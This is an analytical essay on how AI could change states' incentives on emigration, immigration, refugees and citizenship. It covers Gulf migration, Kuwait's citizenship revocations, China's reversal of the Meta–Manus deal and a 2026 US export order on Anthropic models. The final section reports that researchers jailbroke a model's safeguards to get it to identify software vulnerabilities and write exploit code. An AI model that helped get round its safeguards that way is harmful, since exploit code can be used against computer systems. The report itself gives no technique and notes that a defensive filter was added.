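AI could make it more dangerous to let one researcher leave. Qian Xuesen needed years and thousands of engineers to turn his knowledge into missiles for China. Someone who knew how to train a better model could explain the method to a rival whose AI systems might do much of the remaining work in weeks. Governments might therefore tighten exit controls on AI researchers even while depending on them less.

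## Who would admit migrants if AI did most of the work

A researcher who gets past a travel ban still needs another country to let them in, and international law protects leaving a country much more than entering one. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), everyone may leave any country and return to their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a treaty, made the right to leave binding, with exceptions for national security and similar reasons. (China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it.) Neither document gives anyone a general right to enter a foreign country.

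### What refugee law adds

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Poverty and unemployment don't count as persecution. The convention prohibits refoulement and gives refugees some rights where they are, but it doesn't oblige a state to let them settle permanently or to bring in anyone who is still abroad.

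Governments can therefore avoid most of these duties by keeping people from arriving. They require visas, which they rarely issue to people who want to claim asylum, and they fine airlines that carry passengers without them. In 1993 the US Supreme Court ruled that the convention did not apply at sea, so the coast guard could stop Haitians there and return them to Haiti. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Italy in a similar case in 2012, under European law.

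Philosophers disagree about whether leaving and entering a country should be treated so differently. Christopher Heath Wellman compares a state that keeps a citizen by force to a husband who won't let his wife leave, but he argues that states may also choose whom they associate with, and so may turn newcomers away. In *The Right to Emigrate*, Sharp (2023) argues that the ability to leave matters partly because it lets people escape a state that treats them as inferiors. Sharp concludes that the same reasoning supports a limited right to immigrate, since other states have duties too.

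Sharp also imagines a world with one huge state, Macroland, and a few tiny ones. A ban on leaving Macroland would close off few places to live, yet it still seems to wrong the people who live there. The government of a large AI power could defend such a ban by telling its citizens that they have half a continent to choose from, but Sharp's example suggests that this defense would be inadequate.

### Two arguments about citizens, extended to migrants

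Governments usually defend large-scale immigration by saying they need workers and taxpayers. AI could remove that reason. The theory behind this worry comes from two works mainly about citizens.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten their rulers' hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that replaced human labour would remove the first reason. Drago and Laine compare the result to rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil and often neglect their people. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent in the average OECD member, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Drago and Laine expect the corporate tax share to grow as AI companies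 become the main source of revenue.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence may matter even more than elections. If AI took over these roles, the paper argues, politicians would lose little by ignoring voters. Paying everyone an income from AI profits would not restore the balance, because the state would have economic leverage over the people it paid.

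Neither work makes an argument about immigration policy. In setting out their theory, Drago and Laine mention immigrants only in a footnote, which compares advanced AI to a billion smarter, cheaper and faster immigrants arriving overnight. Kulveit and colleagues' discussion of states covers taxes, security and law. But if the theory is right, it should apply even more strongly to migrants than to citizens, because someone waiting abroad for a visa can't vote or riot, as citizens who pay no tax still can. Most applicants could fall below the threshold (y + v < c) at which governments in the circle model turn people away.

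A formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood shows how far labour taxes could fall. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use it to give the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of the whole economy:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to the tax. If ε is set to 1 for illustration and α is 0.4, close to the American figure today, the maximum is 37.5 percent. If AI raised α to 0.9, the maximum would fall to about 9 percent.

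Irwin and colleagues propose taxing the use of AI instead, at the point where the final customer pays. A government that did this would still gain from residents with money to spend, whether or not they worked.

The comparison with oil states needs some care. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Oman. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, a country with similar resource income per person. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's rate was still 109. Eibl and Hertog think Gulf rulers built welfare states because they feared revolt, but rulers have no reason to fear revolt from foreigners who have not yet arrived.

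### Foreign workers in the Gulf

The six Gulf monarchies host about a tenth of the world's migrants, though the theory might seem to predict that states living largely on oil and gas would admit few people. GLMM's *Total population and percentage of nationals and non-nationals in GCC countries* gives official figures for four of them. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) publish no breakdown by nationality, so the table uses De Bel-Air's (2025) estimates from *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries*.

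| Country | Foreign share of population | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 88% | 2022 |
| United Arab Emirates | 87% | 2022 |
| Kuwait | 68% | 2024 |
| Bahrain | 53% | 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | 44% | 2024 |
| Oman | 43% | 2024 |

The six Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) states admit foreigners to work. Gulf News' *Nearly half of GCC jobs face disruption within 20 years, officials warn* reports that 19 million of the region's 24.6 million workers in mid-2024 were foreign. In some of these states, foreigners hold up to 99 percent of private-sector jobs, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Most foreign workers have temporary visas, and many depend on a particular employer for the right to stay. None of the six states has joined the Refugee Convention.

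Governments can reverse this kind of admission quickly. The number of foreign residents fell by 4 percent between 2017 and 2018, when several Gulf states deported people and raised fees for work and residence. It fell again during the pandemic and then rose by 7 percent between 2021 and 2022.

Very few foreigners ever become citizens of the Gulf states. According to Migration Information Source, these states still class them as temporary workers, whereas many immigrants to Europe and North America can eventually naturalise. The political scientist Margaret Peters (2015), in *Open Trade, Closed Borders*, describes Saudi Arabia as granting citizenship only to foreign-born wives. Saudi Arabia has since naturalised some scientists and other experts by royal decree, and since 2021 the UAE has let officials nominate investors, doctors and artists for citizenship.

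Oil money gives Gulf governments a reason to admit foreign workers without making them citizens. Citizens receive a share of the money through public jobs, housing and services, so a new citizen has a claim on it, while a temporary worker mainly helps to produce more. A country that lived on AI profits would face the same choice about whether to grant citizenship, but would have less need for foreign workers.

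The Gulf's experience therefore supports the theory only in part, by showing that a state with resource wealth will admit millions of people on poor terms while it needs their labour. Any claim about what happens when it stops needing them is still a prediction. The official quoted in Gulf News warned that nearly half of traditional jobs could face disruption within 20 years, and called for training and a continued balance between local and foreign workers. If machines did take those jobs, a Gulf government could greatly reduce its population just by not renewing visas.

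### Kuwait's withdrawal of citizenship

Even people who obtain citizenship can lose it. In March 2024, Kuwait began a campaign that has taken nationality from at least 50,000 people, and probably many more. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* cites a group that tracks decrees in the official gazette and had counted 71,059 cases by 15 April 2026, or 4.6 percent of Kuwaiti citizens. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that the total might reach 250,000 to 300,000 once it included relatives who held citizenship through the people named in the decrees.

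Most of the people who lost Kuwaiti citizenship had obtained it legally, according to New Lines Magazine, although the government says it is removing forgers and people with a second nationality. In about two months from December 2024, the government revoked the citizenship of an estimated 31,703 women who had become Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men. Many had given up their original nationality to do so and may now have none. The government also revoked the citizenship of people naturalised for exceptional service to the country, such as a well-known singer.

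In April 2026 a new decree strengthened Kuwait's authority over citizenship (bne IntelliNews, *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules*, 2026). The government stripped 415 people of citizenship in October, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026), and another 33 in December (Arab Times, *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026).

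New Lines Magazine links the campaign to a nativist movement and to the emir's closure of parliament, where Bedouin politicians, many from naturalised families, had formed much of the opposition. Falling demand for labour did not cause it, but Kuwait has no personal income tax, so the government lost little revenue when it removed these people. When an interviewer suggested there might be fewer Kuwaitis as a result, the interior minister replied, "Let the population be whatever it will." If the government had depended on those people's taxes, its finance minister would probably have objected.

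### When employers stop asking for migrants

Peters's main finding is that freer trade led rich countries to restrict low-skilled immigration. Employers who rely on cheap labour lobby for open borders. When a country lowers its tariffs, imports put some of these employers out of business, and the workers they lay off become available to other firms. Businesses then have less reason to lobby, and politicians can please voters and unions who want less immigration.

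To test this, Peters coded the immigration laws of 19 states and territories between 1783 and 2010 on twelve aspects, such as quotas, skill requirements and deportation, and combined them into an index from about −2 (closed) to 2 (open). Cutting the average tariff from 17 to 4 percent was associated with immigration law 0.39 points more restrictive (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.64), about half a standard deviation. The estimate controls for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in a given year. It includes Kuwait but not Saudi Arabia, for which Peters had no trade data.

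Peters argues that immigration policy did not drive trade policy. If it had, closing the border should have led employers to demand tariffs, because employers who can't hire migrants find it harder to compete with imports. The two policies would then have opened and closed together, but in the data one opened as the other closed.

The evidence on automation, which matters more for AI, is thinner. Peters expected labour-saving machines to reduce employers' interest in migrants just as imports do. Apart from the effect of trade, Peters found that policy tightened by about 0.02 points a year, which would add up to one point on the index over 50 years. But the variable used for automation only counts years, so this estimate would also include the effects of growing welfare states or cheaper air travel. A separate check using data on technology adoption, available for only a few countries, pointed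 in the same direction.

If the mechanism carries over to AI, the migrants most welcome today might lose their sponsors first. AI can already do much of a programmer's work, while construction firms and care homes still need people. Technology companies might stop lobbying for engineers' visas years before farms stop asking for fruit pickers.

However, employers' needs aren't the only influence on immigration policy. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs sharply and tightened immigration at the same time, although Peters's theory predicts that employers would win more visas in that situation. Peters notes that countries also closed to both goods and people during the Great Depression, but unemployment was very high then and fairly low in 2025.

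Some politicians and executives already argue that technology should replace migrants. In March 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, called cheap labour a crutch that holds back innovation, and grouped immigration with moving factories abroad as sources of it. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI made it hard to see why a country would need large-scale immigration, except of people with very specialised skills. But in November 2025 President Trump defended visas for skilled workers, saying that Americans lacked certain talents.

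Fear of automation may turn voters against immigration before employers stop needing migrants. In 2020 the psychologists Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz reported that people who saw automation as a threat to jobs tended to view immigrants more negatively. Their study predates the current generation of AI, and the link doesn't show that one attitude causes the other. But it is consistent with the idea that people competing for fewer jobs would blame immigrants because they are visible competitors.

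### Why rich states might still admit people

Great wealth could also make refugees cheaper to support relative to national income, but only if support per refugee grew more slowly than average income. Suppose average income is $50,000 and supporting a refugee costs $20,000 a year. Supporting refugees equal to 1 percent of the population would then cost 0.4 percent of national income. If AI raised average income tenfold and the cost per refugee stayed the same, that share would fall to 0.04 percent. If support per refugee also rose tenfold, the share would still be 0.4 percent.

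Norway shows that a country with large oil revenues can admit refugees on good terms. It has given temporary protection to tens of thousands of Ukrainians since 2022, more than 1 percent of its population. Its oil fund holds over $300,000 per resident. If newcomers amounting to 1 percent of the population received an equal claim on the fund, each existing resident's notional share would fall by about $3,000. But while it was housing the Ukrainians, Norway cut the number of refugees it resettles through the United Nations by more than half.

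Drago and Laine stress that Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, so it is a good example of what institutions can do with resource wealth. But Norway still needs workers and gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, so we can't infer from it how a rich democracy would treat refugees whose work had no value.

Rivalry gives states another reason to admit people, one that needn't depend on labour. About 200,000 Hungarians fled after Soviet troops crushed their uprising in November 1956, most of them to Austria. Some 100,000 moved on to other countries within about ten weeks. American law set aside only 865 visas a year for Hungarians, but President Eisenhower used an emergency power to bring in most of the roughly 38,000 the United States accepted. Western governments publicised the arrivals as evidence against communism.

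The Hungarians were also mostly young, and many had skills that the booming Western economies could use. By contrast, when 32 countries met at Evian in 1938 to discuss Jews fleeing Nazi Germany, unemployment was high and almost none offered to take many more. The cases differ in too many ways to separate the effect of propaganda from that of demand for labour, but they give little reason to think that sympathy alone would have been enough.

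A rival AI power might welcome a famous dissident or a few thousand defectors. It would gain much less from admitting millions, or from helping people who flee a country outside the rivalry. Today's AI powers also don't look generous toward refugees. The United States cut its annual refugee ceiling from 125,000 to 7,500 for the year that began in October 2025. China took in more than 250,000 people from Vietnam around 1979 and has settled very few refugees since.

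### What evidence would separate the two views

Both views imply fewer work visas as AI replaces labour. They differ on people whom states admit for other reasons. If governments admit refugees and relatives partly because these people will eventually work, those admissions should also fall as labour supplies less of the state's revenue. If wealth makes generosity easier to afford, they should hold steady or rise. The best test would compare countries with similar politics but different degrees of automation. It would have to count what newcomers receive as well as how many arrive, because Qatar would rank among the most open countries in the world by numbers alone.

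On Peters's account, companies that automate should stop lobbying for visas before governments cut them. Lobbying records could show whether this happens, and so give an earlier sign than visa cuts. In the Gulf, the main indicator is whether long-term residents can stay after their jobs are automated.

Ireland already offers a small test. A few American multinationals, many of them technology companies, pay most of its corporation tax, which made up more than a quarter of all tax revenue in 2023. The country also protected about 100,000 Ukrainians, roughly 2 percent of its population, which seems to favour the more hopeful view. But Ireland was short of workers, and in 2024 it sharply reduced payments to newly arrived Ukrainians. Corporation tax was at a record level by then, but the government had run out of places to house people.

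## Manus and Singapore: shelter in a neutral country

Singapore has not joined the Refugee Convention and takes in almost no refugees, but it welcomes foreign companies. It is a neutral jurisdiction, meaning a state that belongs to no AI pole and deals with more than one. The AI startup Manus moved there from China in July 2025 and agreed in December to be bought by the American company Meta. Four months later the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the sale, and they did.

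### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong founded Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, in China in 2022. Its first product was a browser extension that gave access to several AI models. In March 2025 it released Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as coding and market research. The agent runs on Western language models because Manus does not build its own (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). A month after the release, the Silicon Valley investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at $500 million.

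American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI companies, and the US Treasury began to examine Benchmark's investment in Manus. The company's leaders discussed setting up a headquarters outside China, according to Osawa's *Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Navigates U.S.-China Tensions After Benchmark Deal*. In July the company closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. GMT Eight's *Manus Exits China Market Amid $500 Million Valuation* (2025) reported that about 40 of the 120 employees, mostly core technical staff, were to move, and that the company laid off the rest.

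The move to Singapore got around both American and Chinese restrictions. Crellin mentions the American limits on investment and Chinese rules that made it hard for AI startups to send money and intellectual property abroad. According to Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, the move could also have helped Manus obtain advanced Nvidia chips, which American export controls keep from China.

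Meta announced at the end of December that it was buying Manus. The price was about $2 billion, four times its April valuation. Fortune (2025) reported that Manus had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within eight months of its launch, and that its early backers included the Chinese investors Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese ownership and would end its operations in China.

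### How China undid the sale

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check the purchase against the rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state economic planner, summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both men were based in Singapore but went to Beijing, where officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to three unnamed people cited by the Financial Times. A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported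 Exit Ban* (2026).

On 27 April the NDRC published a one-line order prohibiting foreign investment in Manus and requiring the parties to withdraw from the deal. Meta replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", but began to separate the two companies. In June it barred Manus from its internal data systems and told its staff to stop using the product for work. Returning the money was harder because the early investors had already received their share of the price, as The Next Web's *Meta has cut Manus off from its internal systems* (2026) pointed out.

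The founders considered raising about $1 billion from outside investors and turning Manus into a Chinese joint venture. In the end, some of its former investors bought it back for $2 billion in August, with the management taking part. Benchmark did not join them. According to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026), Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced that, to satisfy regulators, the company would delete data some customers had created since 29 December 2025, though they could back it up first.

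Manus declared itself independent again on 1 September, with its founders still in charge. In October it raised more than $500 million in a round led by the private equity firm Boyu Capital, with Tencent among the other investors. The deal was expected to value Manus at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*).

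Manus was to keep operating from Singapore, with Tencent holding only a minority stake. Hoje Macau's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), citing the Financial Times, adds that China planned to lift the founders' travel ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. There seems to be no public confirmation that he has returned.

### China's legal claim to a Singapore company

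The April order cited only "laws and regulations". The Next Web says the NDRC concluded that the sale broke rules on foreign investment and technology exports, but the published text contains no such finding. Outsiders have had to infer the legal case from which agencies were involved and what Chinese law allows.

The decision was made by the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, according to Caixin's *新加坡谈Manus* (2026). Under rules in force since 2021, this office can examine direct or indirect foreign investments in China that give the buyer control of important technology. If a deal has already closed, it can order the parties to undo it. Although Meta bought a Singapore company, China seems to have considered the business still Chinese in substance. According to Gordon, Chinese authorities pointed to its continued reliance on Chinese talent and technology. Meta's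 promise to end operations in China also implies that some remained.

Export control gives China another claim, which doesn't depend on who owns the company. Since 2020 China has restricted exports of technology that learns users' preferences to recommend content. If some of Manus's code fell under such a restriction, moving it to Singapore could have required a licence even without Meta's offer. According to an AI-generated summary on Caixin's page, Jason Jia of Zhong Lun Law Firm made a version of this argument and also pointed to cross-border data transfers, but acknowledged that evidence could be a problem. In the same summary, another lawyer, Zhan Kai, argues that the agent's planning and memory tools might be controlled technology even though Manus had no model of its own.

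Moving the headquarters removed none of these claims, because they concern where the technology, staff and data came from. But the companies complied without a public legal challenge, so it is unclear how strong the claims were.

### What Order No. 837 adds

State Council Order No. 837, on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July 2026, too late to be the basis for the April decision. Cheng (2026), in *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*, nevertheless connects the two. The law firm Reed Smith says that earlier rules applied mainly to companies, while the new order also covers individuals resident in China. The order counts indirect structures and gaining control of a foreign business as investment, and creates a separate security review.

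Article 13 subjects overseas investment to the rules on export control and data. It covers transferring technology, sending staff abroad, giving technical guidance and training people. Violations can lead to civil or criminal liability and to restrictions on what the investor may do in future.

Suppose a founder living in Beijing now sets up a parent company in Singapore, then sends it the code and 40 engineers. The founder could count as an outbound investor, and the move could require a security review. Posting the engineers abroad could raise export-control questions even if they carried no files. The Chinese government intervened in the Manus case only after the company had left and found a buyer, but Order No. 837 gives the government clearer powers to stop a company from leaving.

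The order's reach over companies that have already left is less clear. Tolomia (2026) writes in *Meta is unwinding its $2 billion AI acquisition* that regulators can use the order against deals involving technology, talent or data of Chinese origin, wherever the company is incorporated. Reed Smith describes a narrower set of covered investors, which might exclude a Chinese citizen who has lived in Singapore for years and starts a company there. Gordon suggests that founders may respond by setting up abroad from the start, in which case China would lose the companies' early years as well.

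### The founders were within reach

The NDRC couldn't send officers to Singapore to take back the company, and as far as is publicly known, Singapore has no extradition treaty with China. But two of the three founders were in Beijing, and the Chinese investors had far more at stake in China than in Manus. Meta was exposed too, because advertisers based in China brought it about $18 billion in 2024, or 11 percent of its revenue, even though its social networks are blocked there.

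It is hard to know which of these mattered most, but the timing suggests that the founders did. A month before the order, China barred them from leaving the country, and reports of a plan to lift the ban appeared when the separation was nearly complete. Regulators had also told Manus that its operations would be left alone after the split, according to *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, which cites the Financial Times. The founders' freedom to travel worked much like the guarantees that Uyghur travellers have to leave behind.

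Refusing the summons might have kept the founders safe, but it would have meant a long exile and possible trouble for relatives or colleagues in China. A ban like theirs would now be easier to justify under Order No. 841, which covers breaches of technology export rules that may endanger industrial or technological security.

Other people have lost the protection of a foreign home by travelling. Li Yanhe, a China-born publisher with Taiwanese citizenship, went to Shanghai in March 2023 to give up his Chinese household registration. The authorities arrested him over books his press had published in Taiwan. He left prison in May 2026 but still could not leave China, according to *Fucha prohibited from leaving China after prison release* (Chen and Yeh, 2026).

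Founders can face this risk outside their country of birth too. Pavel Durov left Russia and eventually based the messaging service Telegram in Dubai. In August 2024 he flew to Paris, where police arrested him over alleged crimes on the platform, and for months he could not leave France. Dubai could protect him only while he stayed out of places where a government with a claim against him could arrest him.

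### Finland, Austria and Switzerland

Neutral countries have sheltered people from great powers before, with very different results. Finland kept its democracy and market economy after the Second World War, but it had lost two wars to the Soviet Union and shared a long border with it. The 1944 armistice required Finland to return Soviet prisoners and some civilians. Roughly 63,000 Ingrian Finns had come from the Leningrad region during the war, and about 55,000 of them returned to the Soviet Union, many after being promised that they could go home. The Soviet authorities sent most of the returnees to other parts of Russia.

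During the Cold War, Finland usually returned Soviet citizens who crossed the border illegally. Alexander Shatravka and three companions walked into Finland in 1974, and the Finns handed them back. Soviet authorities put them in psychiatric hospitals. Finland had joined the Refugee Convention six years earlier, but that didn't protect them. So when British intelligence smuggled the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky out of the Soviet Union in 1985, its officers drove him straight through Finland to Norway, a NATO member.

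Austria became neutral in 1955, after the Soviet Union and the Western powers agreed to withdraw their troops. It let in most of the Hungarians who fled the following year, even though Soviet troops were just across the border. After the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, about 160,000 Czechoslovaks were already in Austria or arrived, but only about 12,000 applied for asylum there. Many returned home and others moved on.

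Roughly a quarter of a million Soviet Jews also passed through Austria in the 1970s and 1980s. They had Soviet permission to leave, so Austria wasn't hiding them from the Soviet Union. In September 1973 Palestinian gunmen seized three of these emigrants and an Austrian customs officer, and demanded that Austria end the transit. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky closed the main transit centre, at Schönau castle, but emigrants kept travelling through Austria by other arrangements. Austria could keep its border open largely because other countries took most of those who arrived.

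Switzerland was surrounded by Germany and its allies for much of the Second World War and depended on German coal. An official commission led by the historian Jean-François Bergier found that the country admitted about 51,000 civilian refugees during the war, including some 21,000 Jews, and turned back more than 20,000 people. In August 1942, as deportations from France increased, the government ordered the border closed to people fleeing only because of their race. Eduard von Steiger, the justice minister, compared Switzerland to a crowded lifeboat.

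Historians still dispute the number of refusals. Ruth Fivaz-Silbermann, who studied the border with France, found that Switzerland admitted more than 12,000 Jews there and turned back fewer than 3,000. The commission's figure also included people who weren't Jewish and other parts of the Swiss border, and could count the same person more than once. The commission did not find that German pressure or food shortages had forced Switzerland to refuse people. Antisemitism and fear of foreigners mattered a great deal, so a neutral country may close its border even when no great power asks it to.

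### Singapore and the Emirates between the poles

Singapore lets American warships use its port facilities, while China is its largest trading partner. It asks few questions of companies from either country. Foreign companies that move their legal home there must be solvent and have enough assets, revenue or employees, but they don't have to explain why they came, according to *Written reply to PQ on trend of foreign technology companies re-domiciling* (Gan, 2026). Singapore also didn't examine Meta's purchase of Manus. The government saw no reason to think the deal would harm competition, according to *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition* (Gan, 2026).

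Singapore did not publicly object when China ordered the sale undone. In July the minister Chee Hong Tat said that nothing in the affair broke Singapore law, and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States (Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026)). Caixin also reported, in Chinese, that he said it wasn't for Singapore to decide whether a technology company could leave its home country. A company that moves to Singapore can get a stable legal system and access to investors, but it shouldn't expect the government to defend it against the country it left.

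Singapore is also careful about American rules. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia invoiced customers there for 18 percent of its revenue, but goods shipped to Singapore accounted for less than 2 percent. In 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. The servers may have contained Nvidia chips covered by American export controls. Singapore said it would not let companies use their links with the country to evade other countries' controls.

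The United Arab Emirates had more to offer but still had to choose between the United States and China on chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by the country's national security adviser, once worked closely with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. American officials and members of Congress worried that advanced technology could reach China through G42. In late 2023 the company's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 also sold its investments in China.

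In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and received a seat on its board, and G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud. In November 2025 the US government allowed the company to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 gained computing power that China couldn't have supplied, but it now needs American approval to expand. (Firms that depend on American models or cloud services have a similar problem.)

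The Emirates as a whole kept its ties with China, and its telephone companies kept using Huawei equipment. But good relations with both powers don't make the country safe for everyone. It has an extradition treaty with China, and in 2018 police in Dubai detained Ahmad Talip, a Uyghur living there legally. His wife says the authorities then deported him to China.

### What makes a neutral country useful

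A neutral country can protect newcomers more easily if neither pole can cut off something the country badly needs. It also helps if both poles want something from the country, which gives each a reason not to punish it, and if the country hasn't promised to return the people or assets in question. The table shows how far the five countries met these conditions.

| Country | Main dependence | What it offered both sides | Duty to return people |
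|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, after 1944 | Soviet trade and goodwill | A buffer between the blocs | Armistice terms, then border agreements |
| Austria, after 1955 | Other countries willing to take refugees | A neutral buffer and meeting place | No general duty |
| Switzerland, 1939–45 | German coal, imported food | Banking and diplomatic services | No general duty |
| Singapore today | Imported food, energy and chips | A port and financial centre | No known extradition treaty with China |
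| Emirates today | American AI chips | Capital, energy and mediation | Extradition treaty with China |

None of the five was fully independent, and Switzerland shows that meeting some of the conditions isn't enough if the government doesn't want the refugees. Austria also had the advantage that it needed to protect most people for only a few weeks or months, so it didn't have to resist pressure over them for years. A company is harder to pass on to another country because it needs customers, suppliers and eventually a buyer.

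In the circle model, adding a third government lowers taxes only because each government sets its own terms. If the third government follows one AI power's rules on chips and sends the other's critics back, an AI engineer or a dissident may still have only one or two choices.

### Two readings of Manus

On one reading, the case shows that moving to a neutral country does not protect a company. Manus had moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and a foreign buyer had paid for it. China still reversed the sale, and Singapore did not object. Singapore has also been of limited help to companies facing the United States. TikTok put its international headquarters there but still faced an American ban, and the clothing company Shein moved there but did not get its planned New York listing, as Gordon notes. Entrepreneur's *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again* argues that some regulatory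 claims on a company remain in place after it relocates.

On the other reading, shelter failed only because the founders went back to China and sold the company to a buyer from the rival power, the United States. China let the company stay in Singapore, and its founders still run it. China also reportedly promised to leave it alone after the split, which suggests that it objected mainly to American ownership rather than to the foreign headquarters. China had earlier not stopped HeyGen, an AI video company founded in Shenzhen, from moving to Los Angeles and raising $60 million in a 2024 round led by Benchmark. But HeyGen left before the rules became so strict, and it didn't sell itself to an American technology giant.

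The second reading fits the outcome better, but it is only limited reassurance for founders. They would have to avoid China, perhaps for life, and give up many of the richest potential buyers. The Manus case also doesn't show which of the founders' two decisions was decisive, because they made both. A clearer test would be a company that sold to an American buyer while its founders refused to return to China, or one whose founders travelled there freely while American investors kept a large stake.

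## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models: firms that depend on one country's AI

Manus runs on Western language models, so even in Singapore it relies on suppliers that are subject to other governments. Access to such models can end suddenly. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans.

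### What happened in June

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, and got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

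*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

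Anthropic's older models kept running, and most customers had used the model they lost for only three days, so the order was a mild test of dependence. A bank that lost a model it had built its systems around for a year would be harmed much more.

On 26 June Commerce exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and access returned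 the next day.

### Who could have used the models

Lutnick required a licence for access from "any destination worldwide" and for any foreign person anywhere, according to the copy of the letter described in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under export rules, a "foreign person" includes a company incorporated abroad but not a permanent US resident (green card holder). The table applies these terms to hypothetical users.

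| User | Licence needed under the 12 June letter |
|---|---|
| American in California | No |
| Canadian in California with a green card | No |
| Canadian in California on a work visa | Yes |
| American in Toronto | Yes |
| Company incorporated in Canada | Yes |

A Canadian engineer who moved to the United States would still have needed a green card to regain access, and green cards often take years to get. A Canadian company could have set up an American subsidiary, but any foreign employees there would still have needed a licence. An American company that moved to Toronto would have lost access.

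Nobody could use the models for the first two weeks, so these distinctions had no practical effect. The exemption of 26 June then made access depend on the employer. A Canadian could use Mythos 5 again if they worked for an approved American organisation, but not if they worked for a hospital in Montreal.

### Whether using a model is an export

American export controls normally cover goods, software and technical information. But someone who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

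The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had concluded in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

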